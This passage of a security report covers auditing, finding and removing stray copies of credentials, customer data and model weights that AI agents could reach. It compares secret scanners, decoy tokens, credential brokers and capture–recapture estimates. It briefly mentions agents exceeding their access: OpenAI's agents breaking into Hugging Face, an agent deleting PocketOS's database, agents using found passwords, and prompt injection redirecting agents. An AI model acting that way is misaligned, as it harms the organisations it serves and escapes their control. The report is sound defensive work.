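| Coding agent with default read rules | High | The whole laptop |
| Office assistant | Very high | Everything the employee can open |

Cleaning up the company's laptops and shared drives does almost nothing to contain an agent during an evaluation. The operator has only a few things to inspect and can rebuild most of them for each run. Software flaws deserve more of the effort, especially if the model is good at finding them. Data hygiene matters more if runs share a cache or a credential, because each agent can then reach data left by the one before it.

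On a laptop, the read rules matter more than any clean-up an individual developer is likely to manage, because restricting the agent to the project puts most stray copies out of reach at once. Files inside the permitted folder can still leak, as they did in the Cowork case, where the agent could see only the folder its user had chosen. A credential broker can remove some keys from the project, but not an exported spreadsheet of customers. Connecting the agent to company mail brings its grade closer to the office assistant's, whatever the file rules are.

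An office assistant depends most on data hygiene, because people use it to search everything they can open. Choosing permissions for each task would help less here. In Noyan's test, permissions to read databases, email and the company wiki accounted for 58% of the cases in which the classifier granted too much, and an assistant that answers questions about the company needs broad read permissions like these. The retailer could stop its assistant from sending mail or changing files and lose little, but the warehouse worker who asks about a delivery would still see the customer's home address until somebody found the spreadsheet.

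## How to audit for stray copies

In an audit for stray copies, an organisation searches, or authorises someone else to search, for its own data outside the places where it means to keep it. The retailer could do one in seven steps.

1. Choose the data that would do the most harm in the wrong hands. For the retailer, that might be customers' home addresses and the passwords to its live systems. An auditor who looks for everything sensitive at once will get more results than anyone can check.
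2. List the authorised homes of that data, which are the authoritative store and each approved copy, such as the nightly backup. Each needs a named person who answers for it.
3. Trace where the data goes from there. The database's logs record who exported what, the mail server records which attachments went to private addresses, and staff can explain what they do when the remote login is too slow.
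4. Search for copies, beginning with the places that the tracing turned up.
5. Test what each agent can read from its own account.
6. Rank the finds by the harm they could do.
7. Repeat the audit on a schedule, and whenever an agent gets a new folder or connection.

The auditor traces copies before searching for them because some are in places the auditor can't search. The retailer has no right to open the buyer's private mailbox, but its own mail server has a record of the price list she sent there. The database log may show that someone in marketing exported the address table in March, and the auditor can ask that person where the file went. Tracing can still miss copies, because logs expire and don't record photographs of a screen.

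### The whole organisation and one sandbox

Auditors can start from the data and look for copies across the whole organisation, or start from the agent in one sandbox and look at everything it can open. Each kind of audit misses things that the other can find.

| | Whole organisation | One sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Account used | One that can read nearly everything | The agent's own |
| Finds | Copies that no agent can reach yet | Whatever this agent could read today |
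| Misses | Home computers, suppliers' systems, and which copies a given agent can open | Copies outside the agent's present reach, and access that comes and goes |

For the sandbox audit, the auditor starts a session with the agent's real settings and lists the files the agent can read, the variables its programs inherit, the addresses they can contact and the services connected to it. The auditor then searches all of this for sensitive data. If the search finds a working credential, the auditor adds whatever it opens to the list, as in the calculation of reach. The auditor can often look up an account's permissions without logging in to it.

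The auditor has to test the agent as well as read its configuration. The developer's usual programs should be running during the test, because Huang's agent could copy a private repository only while a code editor was connected to the same machine. The auditor also has to try each of the agent's tools, since a sandbox rule may cover one tool but not another, as in Claude Code.

A quick first test of a retailer's office AI assistant is to log in as an ordinary warehouse worker and ask for a customer's home address. If the assistant gives it, the retailer has a problem. Failing to get the address proves little, because the assistant might find it if someone worded the question differently. A list of the files the worker's account can open is better evidence.

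### Patterns and randomness

Most credential scanners search for strings that match a pattern, called a regular expression. Many of Amazon's access key IDs, for instance, begin with AKIA and continue with a fixed number of capital letters and digits. Passwords have no such fixed format, so some scanners search for words such as "password" or "pwd" instead. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) found that these searches also flag "testpassword" and pwd, an ordinary Unix command.

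Randomness is another clue, because systems usually generate keys at random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of its i-th different character. One letter repeated many times scores 0, and a string that uses 16 characters equally often scores 4. The formula takes account of how evenly the characters occur but not of whether they spell anything. Basak and colleagues cite a case in which the open-source scanner TruffleHog gave the phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString" a slightly higher score than a random-looking key. Keys written in hexadecimal use only 16 different characters, so they can never score above 4. The password 123456, which nearly two million Adobe users had chosen, scores about 2.6.

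### Checking whether a credential works

TruffleHog, like GitGuardian, can test whether the credentials it finds work. For an Amazon key, it sends Amazon a harmless request for the account the key belongs to. When Basak and colleagues turned this check on, the share of TruffleHog's alerts that were correct rose from 6% to 90%, but the number of alerts fell from more than 90,000 to 611. Without the check, TruffleHog had found 2,323 different real secrets, so the check removed real secrets as well as false alarms. Many of the real secrets it removed had presumably expired, but others may still have worked, since TruffleHog doesn't report a working credential if it can't contact the service that issued it.

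An auditor can use the check to decide what to look at first but shouldn't discard everything that fails it. Because the check is an attempt to log in, the auditor should try only credentials that the organisation itself issued, and only with permission from whoever runs the system. If a customer's or supplier's key turns up, the auditor should tell its owner and let them test it.

### Fingerprints of the original

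The auditor can look for copies of customer records by comparing files with the original. Customer records have no distinctive pattern to search for, and a search for anything that resembles an address would return every delivery note. The simplest way to compare files is to hash each one, which turns its contents into a short fingerprint. Identical files have the same fingerprint, but changing a single character produces a completely different one.

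To find altered copies, the auditor cuts each file into small pieces, such as single rows or runs of five words, and hashes every piece. If A is the set of pieces in the original and B the set in the suspect file, a common measure of similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of shared pieces divided by the number of different pieces in the two files together. This works for near-duplicates but badly for extracts. A spreadsheet with 500 rows from a table of 40,000 scores only 500/40,000, or 1.25%, even though every row in it is a customer's record. Dividing by the size of the suspect file, |B|, gives 100%.

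An extra space in each postcode can break the match, so the auditor should convert both files to the same format first. Text that many documents share, such as the company's standard footer, causes false matches. Pictures don't match until a program has extracted their text.

### The 2023 comparison of secret scanners

Basak and colleagues describe their study as the first to compare secret scanners. They ran five open-source and four commercial tools on 818 public GitHub repositories, and their figures apply to software from early 2023 or before. For an earlier benchmark, Basak and others had extracted 97,479 suspicious strings from these repositories and labelled them by hand. Of these, 15,084 were real secrets, but only 4,457 were distinct.

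Precision is the share of a tool's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of the real secrets it finds. Basak and colleagues measured recall in two ways. The more lenient one counts a secret as found if the tool reports it anywhere in the repository. The stricter one requires the tool to report each copy, at the right line of the right file and version.

| Tool | Alerts | Precision | Different secrets found | Individual copies found |
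|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% | 86% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | Under 1% | 67% | Not measured |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% | 31% |
| "Commercial X" | 86,607 | 25% | 48% | 22% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% | 23% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | Under 1% | 38% | 1% |
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% | 3% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% | 4% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% | Not measured |

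Low precision makes a tool hard to use. At ten seconds per alert, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to check all of SpectralOps's alerts. The last column matters most to somebody who plans to delete copies. GitHub's scanner found more than a third of the distinct secrets but only 3% of the places where they occurred.

Basak and colleagues also found that some tools missed secrets because their rules were outdated. ggshield missed some because it skipped web pages to avoid false alarms, although web pages were among the five file types with the most secrets. Combining tools helps, since TruffleHog found 334 secrets that both Gitleaks and SpectralOps had missed.

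Some of Gitleaks' lead probably comes from the benchmark itself, because its strings were extracted using Gitleaks and TruffleHog. A secret that neither tool recognised was unlikely to be included. *AssetHarvester* (2024), which describes a tool that follows data through a program, reports finding 86 secrets in the same material that were missing from the benchmark.

### Newer tests of scanners

A scanner can miss a key because of the character that follows it, as Mishra showed in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026). Mishra put fake credentials in contexts such as a configuration file, a list and a web address. Gitleaks 8.21.2 normally recognised nine of the ten types in the cross-tool test, but it missed six of those nine whenever a comma or closing bracket came next. Its rules for these types list the characters that may follow a key, and the list omits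 both of those characters. It also omits the ampersand, which often follows a key in a web address.

A scanner's measured detection rate can depend as much on the design of the test as on the scanner. With live checks turned off, TruffleHog detected 67% of the credentials it covers when each was alone in a file and all of them when a file held several. It reported an Amazon key only if the matching secret key was nearby. Mishra declined to rank the three scanners in the study, one of which was Mishra's own. Each scanner either always or never recognised a given type of credential, so the 400 test strings of ten types amounted to only ten observations, too few to show which scanner was better.

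Real credentials are harder to find than generated ones. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, examined about 2,000 web applications at one organisation, with its permission. In 113 of them, the code or data sent to visitors' browsers contained live credentials. Gorijala used an AI model to help compile a list of 194 credentials from these applications, then tested nine scanners on it.

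The best conventional scanner, TruffleHog, found 37% of the credentials. SecretSifter, which Gorijala wrote, found 78%. All nine scanners and the AI model missed 27 credentials (14%), which people found only by reading the code. Another 37 items on the list were encrypted settings, which count as plaintext because the decryption key was in the same code. SecretSifter was the only scanner to find any of these, and it found all 37.

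The 78% probably overstates SecretSifter's performance. Gorijala says that none of its rules came from the list, but *SecretSifter* (2026), a later paper about the tool, acknowledges that the developer already knew which kinds of credential the organisation used when writing several detection categories. Any auditor can use the same kind of knowledge. When Gorijala gave TruffleHog six extra rules for credential types common at the organisation, its recall on a subset of 129 credentials rose from 7% to about 50%. An auditor may gain more by adding rules for the organisation's own credential types than by switching scanners.

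### Language models as classifiers

A language model can judge a suspicious string by the text around it. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, used patterns to find possible secrets, then gave each one to a model along with 200 characters of surrounding code. Their best model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on labelled examples, was small enough to run on a desktop computer. It wrongly flagged 4 of 1,500 harmless strings and missed 37 of 1,500 real secrets.

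Half the strings in this test were real secrets, a much higher share than an auditor would find. If a scan produced a million candidates and 1,000 were real, the model would, at the same error rates, correctly flag about 975 and wrongly flag about 2,660, so only around a quarter of its alerts would be correct. Checking those alerts would still be far less work than checking a million strings by hand. The reported error rates may also be too low. Rahman and colleagues used the same benchmark as Basak and colleagues, including nearly all of its 15,084 real secrets. Only 4,457 of those were distinct, so some test secrets were probably also in the training data.

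A classifier like this can reject false alarms but can't recover anything that the patterns missed. To find what they missed, a model has to read whole files. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested this with three models on a local server, and they flagged a lot of harmless code. One of their supposed secrets was calendar.MONDAY, a standard name for a day of the week. Stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, though the one that helped Gorijala still missed 27 credentials.

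Agents have also created places that older scanners weren't designed to search. Chen and colleagues point out that a credential in an agent's skill may be part of an instruction in ordinary English.

### Planting copies to measure recall

Published recall figures come from other people's data, so an auditor needs to estimate how much a search missed in their own organisation. One way is to plant harmless copies and count how many the search finds. The retailer could invent 50 sets of customer records, each with a unique marker, and hide them in the kinds of places where real copies collect. Whoever runs the search shouldn't know where the planted records are.

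Suppose that the search finds 41 of the 50. Its recall is then 41/50, or 82%. The sample is small, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n items:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a search finds 41 of 50 planted copies (p = 0.82), the interval for its detection rate runs from about 69% to 90%. If the same search found 300 real copies, the estimated total is 300/0.82, or about 366, with a range of roughly 333 to 434. The search has therefore probably missed between 33 and 134 real copies. Planting 200 copies and finding 164 would narrow the range for the total to about 346–394.

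The method assumes that the planted copies are as easy to find as the real ones, and a poor choice of hiding places can badly distort the result. Suppose that 45 of the 50 were in text files, where the search found 40, and five were in screenshots, where it found one. If 240 of the 300 real finds were in text files and 60 in screenshots, the auditor should estimate the two groups separately:

240 ÷ (40/45) + 60 ÷ (1/5) = 270 + 300 = 570.

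Five planted screenshots are too few to make 570 reliable, but enough to cast doubt on 366. The auditor should plant more screenshots and search again.

The planted copies also have to stay in place and keep their markers. Researchers who count hard-to-reach groups of people by handing out bracelets or key chains have a similar problem, and *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists the assumption that nobody loses or misidentifies the gift. If a colleague deleted two planted files before the search, recall would be 41/48, or 85%. Afterwards, the auditor has to remove all the planted copies, including any that were copied into a backup.

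### Comparing two independent searches

An auditor can also estimate the total without planting anything, by searching twice with different methods. Suppose that one search finds 120 copies and another finds 90, with 60 in common. The second search found 60 of the first one's 120, which suggests that it finds half of all copies. If its 90 finds are half the total, the total is 180. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180,

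where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each search and m is the number found by both. Together, the searches found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different copies, so about 30 remain. A standard formula for sampling error puts the total between about 161 and 198, which means that anywhere from 11 to 48 copies could be left.

Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Software engineers adopted it to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a design, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts. It depends on four conditions, which *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out for a count based on two lists:

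- The two searches are independent, so that finding a copy in one doesn't make finding it in the other more or less likely.
- The auditor can tell when both searches have found the same copy.
- Every copy has the same chance of being found.
- No copies appear or disappear between the searches.

The estimate assumes that every copy is equally likely to be found, which is almost never true of stray copies. Suppose there are 200 copies, 100 easy to find and 100 hard. Each search finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 100 in all. On average, the two searches share 81 easy copies and one hard one, so the estimate is 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122. Together they have found 118 different copies, so the auditor concludes that about four remain, when the true number is 82.

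When two searches are not independent, the estimate of how many copies exist is usually too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the hospital doctors who record a case of disease are often also responsible for reporting it to other registers, so the lists overlap too much and the number of cases is underestimated. Two pattern-based scanners would have the same problem. A search of file contents and a trace from the export logs are more independent, though both could still miss a photo of the data taken with a phone. The review recommends at least three sources, because a third is needed to test whether the first two are independent.

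Other mistakes make the estimate too high. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities* notes that its estimate for Cambodia would be inflated if some children moved between the two counts or if the researchers failed to recognise a child they had already counted. In the retailer's case, if the two searches record file names differently and the auditor misses ten of the 60 matches, the estimate rises to 120 × 90 / 50 = 216. Scanners can cause a similar problem because they print the same key in different forms, so Basak and colleagues matched keys by similarity. In a sample they checked by hand, they got 97% right.

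The more common errors make the total too low, so an auditor should treat the estimate of 30 remaining copies as a minimum. A large estimate is still useful, because the organisation then knows that its search was poor.

### Ranking the finds

If an audit finds 300 copies, the most urgent are those that an agent or many employees can already open and that would do serious harm. One working database login on the retailer's file share should be dealt with before 200 copies of last year's price list, even if the price list is easier to find.

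Most scanners don't report what a credential opens. *AssetHarvester* links each secret in a program's code to the system it protects, such as a particular database server. Where no tool can do this, the auditor has to ask the people who run the system. If nobody knows what a credential opens, it should stay near the top of the list until somebody finds out.

A ranking mistake can leave a working credential exposed. In May 2026, attackers used a compromised software package to get credentials belonging to Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. The company detected the activity on 11 May and quickly replaced many tokens, but it missed one linked to an automated process that it had judged unaffected. The attackers used that token to enter the company's code repositories, and the company received a ransom demand on 16 May.

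A sandbox audit is quick enough to run automatically whenever an agent's settings change. Auditing the whole organisation takes much longer and may be possible only once or twice a year. If the auditor uses the same methods each time, the new copies found show how quickly copies are accumulating and which teams or programs are making them.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or canary token, can help the organisation find out whether anyone is using copies that a search missed. It looks like a working key but opens nothing, and any attempt to use it triggers an alarm. Nobody needs it for their work, so almost every alarm is worth investigating.

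Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025) describes an earlier intrusion, which the company detected on 26 April 2025 when someone set off one of the thousands of decoys in its code and systems. The security team traced the intruder to a recently enabled automated process on GitHub. The process had exposed a limited number of real tokens, which the team cancelled. The company's *Canary tokens* (2025) credits the decoys with revealing the intruder's trail.

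A decoy has to be convincing. Weinberg (2026) observes in *PHANTOM* that many decoys come from templates and contain giveaways such as example.com or a generic administrator's name. A real key in a company's files usually appears near the names of that company's own services. Weinberg built a generator that adds such details and reports that "human acceptance" of its decoys rose from 6% to 100%. However, a formula produced these scores without any human participants, and it rewards the same details that the generator adds.

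The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has been testing decoys with real organisations. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports positive results so far but warns that decoys can create a false sense of security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, 90% of organisations prefer not to reveal that they use such methods, although there is evidence that attackers become less confident when they know decoys are in use. The centre plans to deploy two million decoy tokens.

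An organisation could also use decoys to measure how often its own agents use credentials without permission, a rate that nobody has published. It would put a decoy where an agent is likely to come across it and count how often the agent tries it during ordinary work. If an agent saw the decoy in 300 separate tasks and never used it, the chance of use per task would probably be below 1%, since

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

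The result would apply only to tasks like those 300. If the agent never got stuck on any of them, the result would be little evidence of what it does when stuck. The agent might also recognise the decoy.

Decoy credentials raise an alarm only when somebody uses them, so an agent that only reads a forgotten spreadsheet won't set one off. The retailer can also add an invented customer to its customer database, with an email address that the retailer monitors. Every later full export will contain the invented customer, so the auditor can find copies by searching for the name. A message to the address suggests that a copy has leaked. Staff who send mailings or count customers need a way to exclude the invented one.

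### Risks of the audit itself

A thief or an agent that reads an inventory of stray copies learns exactly where to look, so the inventory should be stored where no agent can read it. It should record each copy's location but not its contents. Many scanners print each secret in full, which turns the report into another plaintext copy. Basak and colleagues left two tools out of their comparison because the tools don't print secrets, which is an advantage for an auditor. They also restricted access to their collection of false alarms, in case some were real secrets.

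Even hashes can reveal the data they were made from. A British mobile number has only nine digits after the initial 07, so a thief with a list of hashed numbers could hash all billion possibilities and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this, as long as the auditor stores the key separately from the hashes.

To find copies everywhere, a scanner needs an account that can read almost everything, and that account's password is more dangerous than most of what the scanner will find. The account should have read-only access that expires when the scan ends, and the machine that runs the scan should not be able to send data to outside addresses. These limits matter even more if an AI agent does the searching, because a prompt injection in any file it reads could redirect it.

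Some commercial scanners send material to their makers. In the 2023 comparison, the company behind "Commercial X" received the repositories and ran the scan itself. This did no harm because the code was public, but scanning customer records this way would leave a copy with another supplier. Running a model on the organisation's own computers avoids that. Rahman and colleagues trained one that took about 0.2 seconds per candidate on a single graphics card, or a little over two days for a million candidates. However, as *Argus* (2025) points out, a model trained on the organisation's own secrets may leak them.

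The audit also affects employees' privacy. Under data protection law in the UK and the EU, an employer that searches staff files is processing personal data. It needs a lawful basis, generally has to tell staff what it is doing, and may look no further than its purpose requires. If the search is likely to create a high risk for the people whose data is searched, the employer has to assess that risk before it starts. Other countries have different rules, so an international company may not be able to run the same scan in every office.

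Automated searches can reduce the intrusion by reporting only matches, so nobody reads the rest of a mailbox. The auditor needs written permission that names the systems to search, and an employer's permission doesn't extend to employees' private accounts or home computers. The retailer can ask the buyer to find and delete any copies of the price list in her own mailbox. Nobody else has to read her mail, but the retailer has to take her word for the result.

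## Removing copies and limiting what they are worth

An organisation can delete the copies its audit found, but the audit probably missed some. Measures that also work on unknown copies are therefore especially useful.

| Measure | What it does | Effect on copies nobody has found |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes the copy | None |
| Retention limit | Removes the copy at a set age | Removes them too, in systems that apply the limit |
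| Encryption with a separate key | Makes the copy unreadable without the key | Protects copies of the encrypted data, but not plaintext exports |
| Rotation | Makes a copied credential useless | Makes them useless too, wherever they are |
| Credential broker | Gives the agent no credential to copy | None, but fewer new copies appear |
| Hardware-bound key | Keeps the key inside a chip | None, but nobody can copy the new key |

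### Why deletion is hard

Suppose the retailer finds the March spreadsheet of home addresses and deletes it from the shared folder. The file server may keep snapshots, which record the disk at particular moments, and every snapshot taken while the spreadsheet was there still contains it. Staff can often open snapshots like ordinary folders, and so can an agent running under their accounts. The server may also have a replica, a second copy that follows changes to the first and so normally deletes the file too. But a synchronised laptop that has been off since May still has the spreadsheet.

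Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index, and the contents stay on the disk until other data overwrites them. Overwriting the file before deleting it solves this on a magnetic disk, but it doesn't work reliably on flash storage, which most laptops and phones use. Flash can't change data in place, so the drive writes the new version somewhere else and leaves the old one until it clears that area.

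In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues took drives apart and read the chips directly to check whether erased data was gone. After writing 1,000 small files to one drive, they found up to 16 old copies of some of them. Every standard method of overwriting a single file failed at least once, leaving between 4% and 75% of the file on the drive in its worst test. The drives' built-in commands for erasing everything did better, but one drive reported success with all its data intact. These drives are old, but a 2025 survey, *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives*, still calls overwriting by software ineffective.

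Snapshots matter much more than these remnants for containing an agent. Programs on the computer can't read the old versions left on the drive, so reading them requires the drive itself and special equipment, which cost Wei and colleagues $1,000 to build. Remnants are a concern for the retailer when it sells or throws away a laptop.

### Destroying the key instead

If all the copies are encrypted with one key, destroying the key makes them all unreadable. Boneh and Lipton (1996), in *A Revocable Backup System*, proposed this for backup tapes, because deleting a file from every tape meant mounting them one by one. Their system encrypts each file with its own random key before writing it to tape, and erases that key to delete the file from every tape.

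The keys need a backup too, since a disk failure could otherwise make every tape useless. But an ordinary backup would preserve keys that users wanted to erase. Boneh and Lipton's system therefore encrypts the list of keys with a new master key at every backup and keeps only the latest master key, for instance on paper. Nobody can then decrypt the lists on older tapes. With daily backups, a file becomes permanently unreadable within 24 hours of the user's request to erase it.

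Losing the master key would mean losing all the backups, so Boneh and Lipton suggest relying on several servers. If any three of five servers can together recover the key, two can crash without harm, and two dishonest ones can't recover an old key by themselves.

The US government's guidance on erasing storage allows data to be erased by destroying its encryption key, under certain conditions. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a July draft of NIST's SP 800-88 Revision 2, note that this typically takes a fraction of a second and may be the only workable method for cloud storage, where customers can't get at the physical disks. They advise against it if the device held sensitive data before encryption was turned on, or if nobody knows whether it did. The method can also fail if a backup or a third party holds a copy of the key. NIST's *Guidelines for Media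 Sanitization* (2025), the notice announcing the final version in September, lists new advice on when relying on keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

In *File System Design with Assured Delete*, Perlman points out that reliably destroying every copy of a key is difficult, and proposes handing the job to an outside service that the owner needs to trust only minimally.

Someone exported the marketing spreadsheet in plaintext, so it would stay readable even if the retailer destroyed the database's key. Boneh and Lipton acknowledge a similar gap in their system, where a copy of a protected file doesn't inherit the protection. Destroying the key works for backups, snapshots and replicas of encrypted data, but somebody still has to find and delete plaintext exports.

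### Retention limits

A retention limit deletes files automatically at a set age, so nobody has to find them. The number of copies in a folder depends on how fast people add them and how long each copy stays. If the retailer's staff save 20 exports a month and never delete any, the folder holds 720 after three years. With a 30-day limit, it holds about 20. If an agent had an independent 0.1% chance of being able to read each copy, the limit would reduce its chance of being able to read at least one from 51% to 2%.

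The limit works only where the retailer can enforce it, which excludes the buyer's private mailbox. Staff who need a file for longer may also move it somewhere without a limit. The retailer can reduce this by letting them extend the date if they give their name and a reason.

### Keeping data out of a system

An organisation can also ban certain data from a system. HackerOne, which runs programmes for researchers to report security flaws to the companies affected, had done this before thieves copied its sales records in June 2026. It shared some sales data with Klue, whose software helps sales teams compete with rivals.

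FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), a warning from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, describes the breach, which Klue detected on 12 June. Attackers used a stolen service-account credential to enter Klue's systems and took the tokens that connected Klue to its customers' accounts at Salesforce and other services. They then copied sales and support records in bulk. More than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected, including LastPass and BeyondTrust. FINRA advised firms to revoke and replace the tokens at once. Doing so stops further copying but can't recover the data already taken.

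HackerOne's *Security Advisory* reports that the attackers copied business contact details and sales records. It adds that "no customer vulnerability data is permitted" in the company's sales system, and that the company's preliminary investigation found no sign that anyone had accessed such data. A list of unfixed flaws in customers' software would have been far more useful to criminals than phone numbers, so the rule probably limited the harm.

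However, this is the company's own early account, and a rule doesn't guarantee that the data stays out. Cloudflare never asked customers for keys, but its support records contained them. A company with such a rule should also search the system for data the rule forbids.

### Rotation and why it seldom happens

To rotate a credential, a company issues a new one, gives it to every program that needs it, checks that the programs work and then cancels the old one. Only the last step makes stray copies of the old credential useless. If the company leaves the old credential active in case something breaks, it has two working credentials to protect.

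Many owners never cancel leaked credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), a web summary of its annual study, shows how many of the credentials GitGuardian confirmed each year still work.

| Year GitGuardian confirmed the leak | Still working |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners who act on a leak seem to do so early. Almost a quarter of the 2025 credentials had already stopped working, and the share still working was only 13 percentage points lower in the 2022 group, which had three more years to be fixed. A year earlier, GitGuardian had found nearly 70% of the 2022 group still working. If those credentials keep failing at the same pace, half of the ones that work today will still work in nearly eight years. Both groups leaked on public GitHub, where companies like GitGuardian look for credentials, but nobody is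 likely to warn the owner of a password in a private folder.

The main obstacle to rotating credentials is the work and disruption it causes. GitGuardian explains that the same credential may be in build systems, several code repositories, packaged software and suppliers' settings, and cancelling it breaks every program that still uses an old copy. Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer signing keys after the process contributed to an outage. An organisation can make rotation easier by having programs fetch each credential from one place when they need it, so that only that place has to change.

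Credentials that expire automatically are better still. If a company replaces a key every 90 days, a copy made at a random moment works for another 45 days on average. A copy of a one-hour token works for another 30 minutes on average. That is still long enough for an agent that uses the token immediately, but any one-hour tokens in last month's session logs have expired.

### One request through a credential broker

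A credential broker lets an agent use a service without holding the password. Suppose the retailer's marketing agent needs the value of last month's orders. The retailer runs a broker outside the sandbox, and the network rules let the agent contact the order system only through the broker.

1. The agent asks the broker for the total and supplies no password.
2. The broker identifies the agent's session from the connection, ignoring anything the agent writes about who it is.
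3. The broker checks the session's rules, which allow it to read order totals but not to see addresses or change anything.
4. The broker gets the order system's password from a vault, adds it to the request and sends the request on.
5. The order system checks the password and returns the total.
6. The broker logs the request, removes any credential from the reply and passes the total to the agent.

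The agent's conversation, logs and memory files now contain the total but no password. When the retailer changes the password, it updates only the vault.

The broker protects the password, but the agent can still misuse any access the broker's rules allow. A prompt injection could make the agent request anything on the permitted list, and a broker whose rules allowed the agent to delete storage volumes would not have saved PocketOS's database. The agent may also find an old copy of the password in a folder and try to log in directly. The network rules should block that login, but the retailer should also rotate each password when moving it to the broker.

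Many existing connections would have to change. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

### When the broker itself fails

A broker that holds every password is an attractive target. GitGuardian found a flaw in Smithery, a site that hosts MCP servers, that exposed a token with far too much access. An attacker could have used it to run programs on all of the 3,000 or more hosted servers and obtain the keys of thousands of customers. Customers of Klue, which wasn't a broker for agents, also suffered because one company held many tokens.

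The danger is real, but without a broker the same passwords are usually spread across many computers, often in several places on each. An organisation can watch one broker much more closely than hundreds of laptops, and can replace everything in it after a breach. It can also limit the damage by giving each department its own broker and storing only credentials that expire soon and give limited access. No agent should be able to change the broker's rules. If a broker crashes, its agents stop working, so staff need another way to do urgent jobs.

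### Keys that stay in a chip

A thief can use a stolen token whether it came from a laptop or a broker. Ganesan proposes replacing such tokens with private keys that never leave a security chip. The service checks each key's signatures with a matching public key, so it never needs a copy of the private key.

In Ganesan's design, a person first signs a mandate that states which services the agent may use, what it may do there and when the permission expires. When the agent wants to act, the service sends a random challenge. The authenticator, a separate program, checks the mandate and has the chip sign the challenge together with the service's address. That address comes from the live connection, not the model, so a prompt injection can't trick the agent into signing in to a fake site with the real site's key. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only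 with that key. For risky actions, the authenticator also asks a person to approve the exact action on their own device.

Ganesan expects this would have blocked a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. That judgement is based on the design, which nobody has fully built yet. Malware on the same machine couldn't copy the key, but it might get the authenticator to sign something. The authenticator is supposed to refuse requests from programs it didn't start, but an attacker with administrator rights can get around that check. People may also approve requests without reading them.

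### Copies of a model's weights

Anyone with an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model if they have suitable software and hardware. Developers save many checkpoints, which are complete sets of weights from different stages of training, and researchers copy them to wherever they run experiments. A developer can't disable stolen weights by changing its own copy, as it could a stolen password, because the stolen copy keeps working on the thief's computers. In 2024, the research organisation RAND advised AI developers to centralise all copies of their weights.

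OpenAI did something similar with one family of internal models after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI reports that it locked down the weights and, by 23 July, had shut down all known workloads using the family. It then found another checkpoint, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

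OpenAI took these steps in response to what the models had done, and its account of them doesn't mention a theft of weights. The checkpoint found on 29 July still shows how hard it is to gather copies after an incident, since OpenAI missed it during a company-wide response. Changing the keys shuts out anyone who has only an old key, but it can't affect a readable copy that somebody has already taken. Centralising the weights before an incident avoids the search but slows research. OpenAI now reviews each use of the affected models before allowing it again.

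### Records that have to stay

Some data has to be kept, for legal reasons or because staff need it. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organisations to consult their privacy and records officers before erasing anything, and note that US federal agencies may destroy federal records only through set legal procedures. Destroying the only key to an encrypted record has the same effect as destroying the record, so it needs the same approval.

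If the retailer must by law keep its invoices for several years, it can keep one protected set and usually delete the duplicates. It should not delete anything that may be evidence in a dispute. Boneh and Lipton suggested in 1996 that an institution might make backups unreadable after three years to prevent lawsuits over old data. Doing this after a lawsuit has begun can be illegal in many countries.

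Old logs are also useful, as the unsolved theft of Microsoft's signing key shows. The retailer could move session logs to an encrypted archive after 30 days and keep the decryption key where no agent can get it. Investigators could still read the logs, though it would take longer.

### What to do first

Restricting the folders an agent can read often requires only a change of settings, so an organisation should do that first. It should also delete any dangerous copy it already knows about. Nobody has compared the remaining measures in a controlled test, but if an organisation can afford only three, these are the best choices:

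1. **Rotation.** The organisation should start with the credentials that open the most sensitive systems and replace them with ones that expire. This works even on copies nobody has found, like the file-share token in the retailer's session logs.
2. **Retention limits.** Rotation does nothing for customer records, and most organisations can't find every export by hand. Many file and log systems can already delete old items automatically, so the main cost is agreeing on the dates.
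3. **A credential broker.** It keeps agents from leaving new copies of passwords in their logs and memory files, and makes later rotations cheaper. It comes third because it takes more work to set up and does nothing about old copies.

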